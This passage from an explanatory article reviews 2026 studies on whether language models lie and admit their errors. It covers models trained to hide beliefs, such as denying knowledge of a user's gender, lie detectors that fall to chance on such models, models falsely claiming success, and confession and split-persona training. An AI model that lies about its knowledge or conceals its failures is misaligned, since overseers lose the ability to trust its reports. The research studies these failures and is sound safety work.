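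It is hard to tell from a model's answer alone which kind of failure has occurred. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may be lying, but it may have come to believe the claim or just learned to repeat it. The researchers therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning showed the belief they were hiding. Some of these models reasoned that the user was female and used this when translating into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

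They then tested several lie detectors. For one, they asked the model whether it had lied and used its internal activations as it answered yes or no, so detection didn't depend on the answer being honest. This detector's median balanced accuracy was 0.81 for models prompted to lie, but 0.65 for models trained to lie. Two other detectors fell to 0.52 and 0.50, which is about chance. A judge that read the models' reasoning reached 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the model's belief.

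These results limit what anyone can conclude from OpenAI's finding that missed admissions come from confusion. The finding is plausible for GPT-5 Thinking, whose reasoning in the word-count example was quite open. If a model had learned to hide information, current detectors could not reliably tell whether it had concealed an error or failed to recognise it.

### Whether the habit of admitting errors lasts

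A model that admits its failures can stop doing so when developers train it for something else. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that already admitted many of its failures, then trained it with a reward only for solving the puzzle. They repeated this training 20 times with different random seeds.

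The 20 models solved between 34.0% and 49.0% of the puzzles, but admitted between 25.7% and 90.3% of their failures. The average admission rate was 62.8%, not far below the starting model's 67.7%, and ten models admitted more than the starting model did. Admission rates therefore varied largely by chance, rather than falling steadily under the reward for solving. In the most extreme of eight further tests, ten runs continued from the same half-trained model with only the random sampling changed, and ended with admission rates between 11% and 88%.

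Feng and colleagues inserted a message saying that a verifier had rejected the answer, but the models did not admit failures more consistently. Supplying the first few words of a report had a larger effect. For these models, starting the report seems to have been a separate difficulty from detecting the error.

An explicit training signal should help keep self-reports stable. Feng and colleagues taught a model a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question", without any rule for when to use it, and after further training its frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use the phrase, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end. Confession training rewards reports separately, so it may make them similarly stable, but this experiment didn't test that. In related experiments on code, a direct reward could strengthen reporting only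 while the model still produced some reports to reward.

Feng and colleagues also tried penalising the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on failed answers. The penalty roughly halved the standard deviation of admission rates between runs of the 1.5B model, from 0.189 to 0.089, but the model solved fewer puzzles. In a 7B model, false claims of success fell from 27% to 14% of failures, and answers that ended without any admission fell from 21% to 2%. These results come from small models working on puzzles, and smaller tests with the Gemma and Phi families did not show the same large variation.

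Another approach keeps the reporter separate from the model that answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts an honest "persona" into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model writes its answer. Training the persona therefore can't change the answers, whereas confession training adjusts the same weights that produce them. Barak and colleagues think sharing those weights may help, because the model can draw on the internal calculations behind its answer when it writes the confession. They had not yet tested whether this makes a model's confessions more accurate for its own answers than for another model's.
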